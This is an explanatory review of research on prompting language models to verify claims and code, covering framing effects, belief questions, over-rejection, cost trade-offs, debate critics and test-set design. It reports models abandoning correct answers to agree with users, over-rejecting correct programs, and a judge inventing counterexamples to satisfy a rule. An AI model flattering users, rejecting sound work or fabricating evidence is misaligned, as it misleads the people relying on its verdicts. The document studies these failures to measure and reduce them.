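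The scores also combine two opposite errors. A model that goes along with the user may falsely reject a treatment that works because the user doubts it, or falsely accept one that doesn't work because the user trusts it. The paper reports only the total, so it can't show whether doubt or trust causes more errors. The believing form of the question also doesn't ask for a verdict. A model that only explains how the treatment is supposed to work is counted as endorsing it, even though it may not have assessed whether the treatment works.

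Good evidence removed most of the effect of the question's wording. Given one helpful document, GPT-4.1 reached 93.0% accuracy on general health even when the question assumed the wrong answer, and GPT-5 reached 98.7%. With a harmful document, GPT-4.1 got only 37.7% right on the neutral question, so misleading evidence reduced accuracy far more than a misleading question did.

Naming an answer in the question can be enough to change a model's answer. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on sorting legal, financial and medical cases into categories without reasoning first. Some questions neutrally asked which of four options was right. Others named one of the four, either the right one or a wrong one. A third kind asked an open question but added a premise that pointed towards a wrong option. The table shows accuracy on the multiple-choice version for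 six of the models.

| Model | Question names the right option | Question names a wrong option | Open question with a misleading premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | 78.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 67.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | 85.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% | 68.2% |

The small models mostly chose whichever option the question named. The larger models did this much less often, which raised their scores when the hint was wrong but lowered them when it was right. As a result, they weren't much better at the task overall. The average of the first two columns is about 58% to 59% for the small model in each family and about 64% for the large one.

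A misleading premise did far less harm than a misleading option in the question. However, accuracy was higher with a misleading premise than with the neutral question, on which all nine models scored between 55% and 62%. A misleading premise shouldn't help, so these premises may have contained useful clues, and the comparison isn't clean.

The result is awkward for claim verification because a verifier's question always names an answer. For example, "Is the Eiffel Tower the tallest structure in Paris?" gives the model a candidate answer, while "What is the tallest structure in Paris?" does not.

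Kim and colleagues also asked yes-or-no versions. Most models were more accurate when the right answer was "yes" than "no", which suggests a lean towards accepting, the opposite of what Song and colleagues and Braun found. The phrasing may have caused this, because two of the three phrasings ended in "correct?" or "right?", which invites agreement. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one case, a customer wants to sue a national chain in a small claims court. The expected answer to "Is this a consumer question?" is "no" because the label is "courts", but a lawyer could reasonably say it is both.

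No model correctly answered all the yes-or-no versions of even one case. Each case had about 63 versions on average, and the models got only 52% to 61% of the individual questions right, when guessing would give 50%. The result therefore reflects weak performance on the task as much as sensitivity to wording.

### How the asker puts the opinion

If an opinion in the prompt can mislead a model, the next thing to know is which kinds of opinion mislead it most. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 21 ways of stating one, with 14 open-weight models and 42,608 factual questions. Each question has a short answer that anyone can look up. The models saw it alone, then with a user's correct suggestion, then with an incorrect one, and had to reply in a word or phrase without reasoning. (Sycophancy is the researchers' term for changing an answer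 to suit the user.)

The suggestions affected every model. Averaged over nine topics, models switched away from 19.5% of their correct answers after an incorrect suggestion. They switched away from 4.5% after a correct one, which roughly indicates how often any extra text changes a correct answer. When a model's original answer was wrong, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer 53% of the time. Larger models were less affected by incorrect suggestions but were no better at correcting their own mistakes without help.

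It made little difference whether users called themselves experts, put pressure on the model or said they would grade its response. Varying any one of these details changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Every version of the prompt still contained the words "I think the answer is X", and that opinion did shift the answers. How sure the user sounded and whom the user cited mattered more. An incorrect answer attributed to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points, while one attributed to ChatGPT lowered it by less.

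An incorrect suggestion lowered accuracy most when the prompt said "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" Accuracy fell by 29 points, from 57% to 28%. The researchers describe this wording as presenting the opinion as shared between the user and the model. But they also tested "We think the answer is X. What do you think the answer is?", which differs only in using "you" instead of "we" in the question. That version lowered accuracy by at most 16 points, because the expert version had the second-largest effect, at 16 points. So at least 13 of the 29 points seem to come from the question and not from the shared opinion.

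The model may simply have answered the question literally. If we think the answer is X, X is the correct reply to "What do we think the answer is?" Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein acknowledge that this wording may change the task. If so, the largest effect in the study comes partly from a misunderstanding about which question the model should answer.

Some "incorrect" suggestions were also not clearly wrong. When asked "What sort of creature is the water moccasin?", models switched away from a right answer in 84% of cases, more than for almost any other question. For category questions like this one, the suggestion was sometimes a broader or narrower label that could also be correct. A water moccasin, for example, is a snake, a viper and a reptile.

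### Fact-checking when the question is about a belief

The opposite misunderstanding occurs when a user asks whether someone holds a belief and the model checks whether the belief is true. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open-weight models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The options were "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". X was true in 500 cases and false in 500, but the right answer was always "yes" because the speaker had just stated the belief.

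The models often answered "no" when X was false. With four positive belief verbs ("believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain"), their accuracy was 86.2% when X was true and 48.3% when it was false. In one case, the speaker supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B answered that the statement was false because the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim. This was historically correct but didn't answer the speaker's question, which was only about what he supposed.

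The researchers then added one of three instructions about fact-checking. The table shows accuracy averaged over the ten models.

| Belief expressed | X is | No added instruction | Must fact-check | May fact-check | Must not fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive belief verbs | False | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Positive belief verbs | True | 86.2% | 84.4% | 87.1% | 94.5% |
| "Vaguely remember" | False | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
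| "Vaguely remember" | True | 83.2% | 83.2% | 81.6% | 89.1% |
| "Seriously doubt" | False | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |
| "Seriously doubt" | True | 54.4% | 43.6% | 62.6% | 78.1% |

The models had to say what the speaker believed, whether or not X was true. Requiring fact-checking made them worse at this, and forbidding it raised their accuracy on false X from 48.3% to 80.7% for the positive verbs. The instruction to check facts led the models to answer whether X was true instead, and the scoring counted those answers as wrong. These results therefore don't show that fact-checking makes models worse at handling false claims.

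The results for "seriously doubt" support this explanation. With this wording, the models did worse when X was true, as expected if they were judging whether the doubt was correct instead of reporting whether the speaker had it. A speaker who doubts a true claim is mistaken, so a model that checks the facts answers "no".

The written reasoning supports the same conclusion. A judge model classified 9,000 samples and labeled about 43% of them as checking whether X was true. When X was false, accuracy was 25.1% in those samples and 75.8% in the rest. Some questions may both prompt a check and be harder to answer, so this difference alone doesn't prove that fact-checking caused the errors, but the experiment with instructions makes a causal link likely.

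All three added instructions, whether they permitted, forbade or required fact-checking, ended by mentioning the question about "the user's stated belief", which reminds the model what the user asked. That reminder may be why even permitting fact-checking raised accuracy on false X by 8.5 points for the positive verbs, and it could also explain part of the gain from forbidding it. Requiring fact-checking lowered accuracy despite the reminder.

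The weakness varied widely between models, and newer ones did not always do better. With the verb "believe" and a false X, Gemma 3 27B was right 97% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 93%. The more recent Qwen 3.5 35B scored 33%, which rose to 96% when the prompt ruled out fact-checking, so the model could do the task but treated it as fact-checking by default. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models.

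Fact-checkers face the same ambiguity whenever a claim reports what somebody said. "The senator said that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899" is true if she said it, although the tower opened in 1889. A prompt to check the facts and reject errors doesn't specify whether the model should check the quotation or the date. The model will reject an accurate report if it checks only the date, but it may pass on the senator's mistake if it checks only the quotation.

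## Choosing and testing a verification prompt

A stricter prompt is worth using only if the false acceptances it prevents would do more harm than the false rejections it adds. That depends on how harmful each error is and how many of the items are correct, so the same prompt may not suit every user. Several published methods aim to catch errors without over-rejection, but some of their tests didn't measure both kinds of error.

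### Costs and base rates

Call the share of correct items π, the cost of a false rejection R and the cost of a false acceptance A. The average cost per item is:

cost = π × false rejection rate × R + (1 − π) × false acceptance rate × A

GPT-4o's code reviews on HumanEval provide an example. Asking for an explanation as well as a verdict raised its false rejections from 43 to 96 of 164 correct programs and lowered its false acceptances from 4 to 0 of 164 buggy ones. The explanation prompt therefore costs less overall if:

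(1 − π) × 4/164 × A > π × 53/164 × R

which rearranges to:

A / R > 13.25 × π / (1 − π)

Accuracy weights the two errors equally, so A / R is 1. The explanation prompt is then more accurate only if π / (1 − π) is below 4/53, which means fewer than 4 in 57 programs (about 7%) are correct. With equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, π / (1 − π) is 1, and the prompt is worth using only if a false acceptance is more than about 13 times as bad as a false rejection.

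| Share of items that are correct | How many times costlier a false acceptance must be |
|---|---|
| 7% | 1 |
| 20% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 13 |
| 90% | 119 |
| 95% | 252 |

Suppose 90% of a company's programs are correct and each false rejection wastes ten minutes of a developer's time. For every 1,000 programs, developers using the explanation prompt would read 627 rejections and find all 100 bugs. With the verdict-only prompt, they would read 334 and find about 98. A missed bug would therefore have to waste about 20 hours of developer time before the explanation prompt was worth using.

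These break-even figures are rough because they rest on four false acceptances out of 164, which a true rate of 1% or 6% could easily produce. For an even mix, the break-even ratio would be about 32 at 1% and 5 at 6%, even if the explanation prompt's true false-acceptance rate were zero. The ratio also depends on the benchmark. Jin and Chen's error rates for the same model and prompts give a ratio of about 10 on MBPP and less than 2 on the 40 QuixBugs tasks.

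The same calculation works for any two prompts. The rise in the false rejection rate divided by the fall in the false acceptance rate is the slope of the line between the two prompts on an ROC plot, and this slope is then multiplied by π / (1 − π). For Farrag's newer models, going from the verdict-only prompt to the full one gives a slope of about 27, but the fall in false acceptances was so small that rounding alone makes this figure imprecise.

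### Listing obligations or comparing behaviour

Jin and Chen (2025) proposed two prompts to reduce over-rejection in code review. Both drop the request for a fix and put the analysis before the verdict. With the first, the model lists what the code must do to meet the requirement, marks each item as satisfied or not, and decides whether the code satisfies all the "essential" ones. With the second, the model summarizes what the code should do, describes what it does, and compares the two point by point.

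The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected. Each cell lists the rates for the verdict-only, obligations and comparison prompts, in that order.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.6%, 28.0%, 14.6% | 36.3%, 51.7%, 31.1% | 37.5%, 30.0%, 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.9%, 32.3%, 26.2% | 33.5%, 30.9%, 37.5% | 27.5%, 17.5%, 15.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0%, 17.1%, 22.0% | 43.1%, 33.9%, 37.3% | 20.0%, 22.5%, 17.5% |

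The new prompts lowered false rejections in 14 of 18 comparisons and raised them in three, although the paper describes both prompts as better across all models and datasets. GPT-4o improved most with the comparison prompt.

But this test contained only correct programs, so a prompt that made the model answer "yes" every time would have scored 100%. The word "essential" could easily make a model more lenient, because the model can then treat an unmet obligation as minor. Running the same prompts on the buggy versions would show whether that happened.

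### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen's 2026 paper did include buggy programs and tested a different remedy. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, a filter runs both versions on the collection's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. The filter bases the final verdict on the test results.

| Original program | Proposed fix | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
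| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accept, because the fix broke working code |
| Fails | Passes | Reject |
| Fails | Fails | Go back to the collection's own tests and let the model judge again, up to twice. If that doesn't settle it, reject |

The next table gives the HumanEval results. Each cell shows the share of correct programs rejected, then the share of buggy programs accepted.

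| Model | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix | The same, with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2%, 2.4% | 70.7%, 0.0% | 23.2%, 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2%, 2.4% | 46.0%, 1.9% | 8.7%, 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6%, 8.5% | 25.0%, 7.8% | 5.8%, 6.4% |
| Mistral Small | 35.9%, 6.7% | 50.0%, 3.7% | 16.5%, 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3%, 17.1% | 82.3%, 4.9% | 27.4%, 6.1% |

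The filter cut average false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% and raised false acceptances by only about one point. For GPT-4o, though, the whole procedure was barely better than asking for a verdict and running nothing. The other models gained more. (The last two columns come from a separate run. Claude's false rejection rate under the full prompt was 36.0% in the main experiment and 46.0% here, so gaps of a few points mean little.)

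The filter also had the advantage of using the tests that come with each collection, which most users don't have. Anyone who has those tests can run them on the submitted program without using a model. With only model-written tests, the filter would probably do worse. Correct programs should pass the collection's tests, so many of the remaining false rejections probably came from mistakes in GPT-4o's extra tests.

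A fact-checker could similarly look up both the claim and the model's correction. If a reliable source supports the original wording, or the two versions mean the same thing, the rejection was unnecessary.

### Questions answered separately

Most claims don't come with tests, so other methods try to get a more independent judgment from the model itself. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early one, in which the model drafts an answer, lists questions that could expose mistakes, answers them, and revises the draft. In one variant, each question gets its own prompt.

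For the claim that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and is the tallest structure in Paris, one prompt could be "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" and another "What is the tallest structure in Paris?" If the prompts leave out the claim, the model can't simply agree with it. The method produces a revised answer, not a verdict, so a verifier must also compare the separate answers with the claim.

The weakness is that all the answers come from the same model. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that without outside data, the method may confirm a wrong answer, especially in specialized fields such as engineering. It could also reject a true claim if the model misremembers the fact. It is therefore better to treat a mismatch as a reason to look up the claim than as proof that it is false. *Do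 I Really Know?* (2026) still uses the idea, training models on examples in which the model answers a reworded question without seeing its first answer, then uses the result to reconsider that first answer.

### Arguments on both sides

A prompt that asks only for faults gives the model one side of the case. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had the model write one argument for the claim and one against it. They call the method ArgLLM. The model may decline to give an argument if it sees no convincing one. It then scores each argument between 0 and 1, and a formula combines the scores with a starting score b for the claim. If the supporting argument scores s and the attacking one scores a:

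final score = b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is higher

final score = b − b(a − s) if a is higher

The system accepts the claim if the final score is above 0.5. One test claim was that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument scored 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. With a starting score of 0.7, the final score is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.15, or about 0.75, and the system accepts the claim. With a neutral starting score of 0.5, the system accepts a claim only if the supporting argument scores higher than the attacking one.

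Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, added a tournament. A judge model compares every supporting argument with every attacking one and picks the more persuasive. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry, which can also rank chess players from their results, turns the wins into strengths:

probability that argument i beats argument j = strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j)

ART averages these strengths with the judge's direct scores before combining them much as ArgLLM does.

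Both teams used sets of about 500 claims adapted from existing question collections. The table compares the accuracy of the largest models they tested and GPT-4o mini, a small model.

| Model and method | Claims from | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought | Arguments on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ArgLLM | Medical exams | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini, ArgLLM | Medical exams | 74% | 72% | 71% |
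| GPT-4o mini, ArgLLM | StrategyQA | 77% | 75% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, ArgLLM | TruthfulQA | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ART | Medical exams | 76% | 74% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ART | StrategyQA | 81% | 82% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ART | TruthfulQA | 82% | 84% | 79% |

Having these models argue both sides usually made them less accurate. Freedman and colleagues' main test covered 22 combinations of model and dataset. The version in the table was more accurate than the better of the plain and chain-of-thought prompts in three of them, tied in two and was less accurate in 17. The version with a neutral starting score, where only the arguments count, was less accurate in all 22.

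Wadhwa and colleagues report better results for small models with ART, but in those tests Llama 3.3 70B judged the small models' arguments, while the plain prompt used the small model alone. The 70B model with a plain prompt was more accurate than any of these combinations. When small models judged their own arguments, ART did worse than the better simple prompt in 11 of 12 comparisons.

Neither paper reports false rejections and false acceptances separately, so we don't know whether weighing arguments for and against a claim reduces over-rejection. The method's main advantage is that a person can see why the system reached a verdict and correct it. In one example, ArgLLM rejected a true claim because an argument against it had a score of 0.9. When the user objected to the argument's faulty reasoning and lowered its score to 0.5, the system accepted the claim.

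### A critic that can agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the best evidence for a method that reduces both errors. A strong model solves a problem, and an equally strong critic says whether it agrees with the solution and why. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. Unlike a model told to find faults, the critic is free to agree, and it is told that it loses if it objects to a correct solution.

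The researchers tested five pairs of models on 976 competitive programming problems or 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In the baseline, the same judge saw only the problem and the solution. The table gives separate error rates for four of the pairs, calculated from the paper's figures, which are shares of all solutions. Each cell shows the result without the critic, then with its opening review.

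| Strong model, judge | Task | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 65% → 30% | 6% → 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 40% → 49% | 35% → 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | Code | 40% → 46% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | 32% → 32% | 21% → 17% |

The critic helped both Qwen3.5 35B, which had accepted too much, and Opus 4.5, which had over-rejected. d′ rose from 1.2 to about 2.2 for Qwen and from 0.6 to about 2.2 for Opus, so both became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the fifth pair, Gemini 3 Flash judged puzzles solved by Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the critic, its false acceptances fell from 16 to 11 and its false rejections from 13 to 0.

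When Opus 4.5 was given the solver's defense of its own solution without a critic's argument, its false rejections fell to 4%, but its false acceptances rose to 70%.

The last two pairs in the table gained little or nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge often failed to check them. In one case, a program printed 4 for an input of zero when the right output was 1. The critic pointed to that input, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence, citing a special rule for zero that the program did not have.

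A full debate, with further speeches from both sides, was no better than the critic's first review and cost more. For Opus, judging a solution cost about $0.43 without a critic, $0.76 with the critic's review and $1.55 with the debate.

Anyone who trusts the critic could use its verdict directly. On the programming problems, the Qwen critic alone was wrong 10.7% of the time, and the judge that read its review was wrong 11.3% of the time. The judge matters when the stronger model might have an incentive to mislead, which is why researchers study debate as a way of supervising AI. The tests covered code and puzzles, and a critic may help less with factual claims it can't check.

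### When skeptical clauses backfire

Elasky and colleagues also tested the wording of the judge's prompt. The original had four extra instructions: to work through an example, to treat the solver's defence as biased, to call a solution wrong only if the judge could give a concrete failing input, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

Removing all four clauses raised Qwen3.5 35B's macro F1 from 0.66 to 0.75 when it judged solutions alone. It made almost no difference to the 122B model. The gpt-oss judge's score fell from 0.79 to 0.72, possibly in part because it more often returned verdicts in a format the software couldn't read.

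The researchers blame the skeptical clauses for making the smaller Qwen judge reject correct solutions. In one debate, it rejected a working program because a line would supposedly corrupt a list when an index was −1, although the previous line ruled that case out. But false rejections made up only 4.7% of its verdicts on solutions alone, while false acceptances made up 17.0%. Even if the shorter prompt had removed every false rejection, macro F1 would have reached only about 0.71, so the prompt must also have helped the judge reject more wrong solutions. This may be because the last two clauses favour acceptance.

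Jin and Chen suggest requiring a concrete counterexample for each rejection. The Qwen judge's prompt had such a rule, and the judge made up counterexamples to satisfy it. The rule is safer if someone checks the counterexample before acting on the verdict.

### Building a test set

These results vary so much between models that a prompt with a published gain still needs to be tested on the model that will use it. A useful test needs equal numbers of true and false claims, drawn from the material the verifier will check. It helps to pair each true claim with a false version that uses the same evidence, so that the model can't tell them apart by topic or length. About half of the false claims should be hard ones, with a true main point and a false detail, because models catch obvious errors much more easily.

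The test set should include some claims that go beyond the evidence without contradicting it. Evaluators should decide in advance whether the verifier is to accept or reject these claims, and state that rule in every prompt. They should then try a version with an "insufficient evidence" option and report how often the model uses it on true claims. A model that sends most true claims to a person this way doesn't save much work, even if it makes few outright errors.

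Labels need checking too. When Seo and colleagues corrected labels and removed ambiguous items, the specialized verifier MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine models. They screened the items with models first, which left about a fifth for people to inspect, at around four minutes each. With the same screening, 400 claims would take one person about five hours. Screening won't find a wrong label that all the models agree with, so a random sample is worth checking as well.

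The baseline should be the plain prompt on the same model and claims. It needs two runs, because verdicts can change between runs even when the prompt doesn't. Later tests should change one thing at a time.

Good changes to try early include listing the error types to look for, adding worked examples and, for users with access to token probabilities, averaging the scores with and without reasoning. In tests by Seo and colleagues, nine worked examples, three for each label, improved all but one of the models. Llama 3.3 70B's macro F1 rose from 78.1 to 84.8. The study doesn't report the two error rates separately, so worked examples need the same test as any other change.

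A final test is to ask the question both ways, for example whether the evidence supports the claim and whether it fails to support it. Labels such as "supported" and "not supported" are clearer here than "yes" and "no", and their order should be swapped in half the trials. A person should check any claim that gets conflicting verdicts.

### A worked example with 400 claims

In a hypothetical example, a team compares two prompts on 200 true claims, 100 ordinary false ones and 100 hard false ones. One prompt is plain, and the other adds "Check every detail before accepting the claim."

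| | Plain prompt | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| True claims rejected | 20 of 200 (10%) | 32 of 200 (16%) |
| Ordinary false claims accepted | 8 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Hard false claims accepted | 22 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| All false claims accepted | 30 of 200 (15%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| d′ | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The added sentence made the model stricter but no better at telling true claims from false ones. By the earlier calculation, the slope is 6 / 5, or 1.2. If true and false claims are equally common, the sentence is worth adding when a false acceptance does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a false rejection. If 90% of the claims in real use are true, that threshold rises to 10.8 times.

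The team also needs to know how far chance could have affected these figures. Both prompts judged the same claims, so it can count the verdicts that changed. Suppose the new prompt rejected 18 true claims that the plain prompt had accepted, and accepted 6 that the plain prompt had rejected. If b and c are these two counts and n is the number of true claims, an approximate 95% interval for the change is:

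(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

This gives a rise of 6 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 10.7. If the team had used different claims for each prompt, the interval would have been about −0.6 to 12.6, and the team couldn't have ruled out no change. For the false claims, suppose 14 verdicts changed to rejection and 4 to acceptance. False acceptances then fall by 5 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 9.1.

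The break-even ratio is less certain than either figure. If false rejections actually rose by 9 points and false acceptances fell by only 2, which the intervals allow, the ratio for an even mix would be 4.5 instead of 1.2. A team that knows a false acceptance does 20 times as much harm as a false rejection could still adopt the sentence for an even mix, but a team that puts the figure at 3 needs more data.

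Small tests are even less informative. The table shows the 95% interval when a model rejects 10% of the true claims in a test.

| True claims tested | 95% interval for the false rejection rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4% to 21% |
| 100 | 6% to 17% |
| 200 | 7% to 15% |
| 1,000 | 8% to 12% |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point rise, a team needs about 260 true claims if the new prompt changes 12% of the verdicts on them. For a 3-point rise, it needs about 870 if the prompt changes 10% of the verdicts. If a test on n false claims produces no false acceptances, the true false-acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so a team needs roughly 300 false claims with no mistakes to show that the rate is below 1%.

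A team that tries ten wordings on the same 400 claims will probably find one that looks good by luck. Freedman and colleagues avoided this by choosing their prompts on separate sets of 200 claims before running the main tests.

The team should repeat the test whenever it changes models, including when a provider updates a model without changing its name. The four clauses that hurt Qwen3.5 35B seemed to help the gpt-oss judge, so a prompt tuned for one model can be wrong for its replacement. If the team keeps the 400 claims and the plain prompt, repeating the test takes little work and shows whether a change in the error rates comes from the model or from the added instructions.
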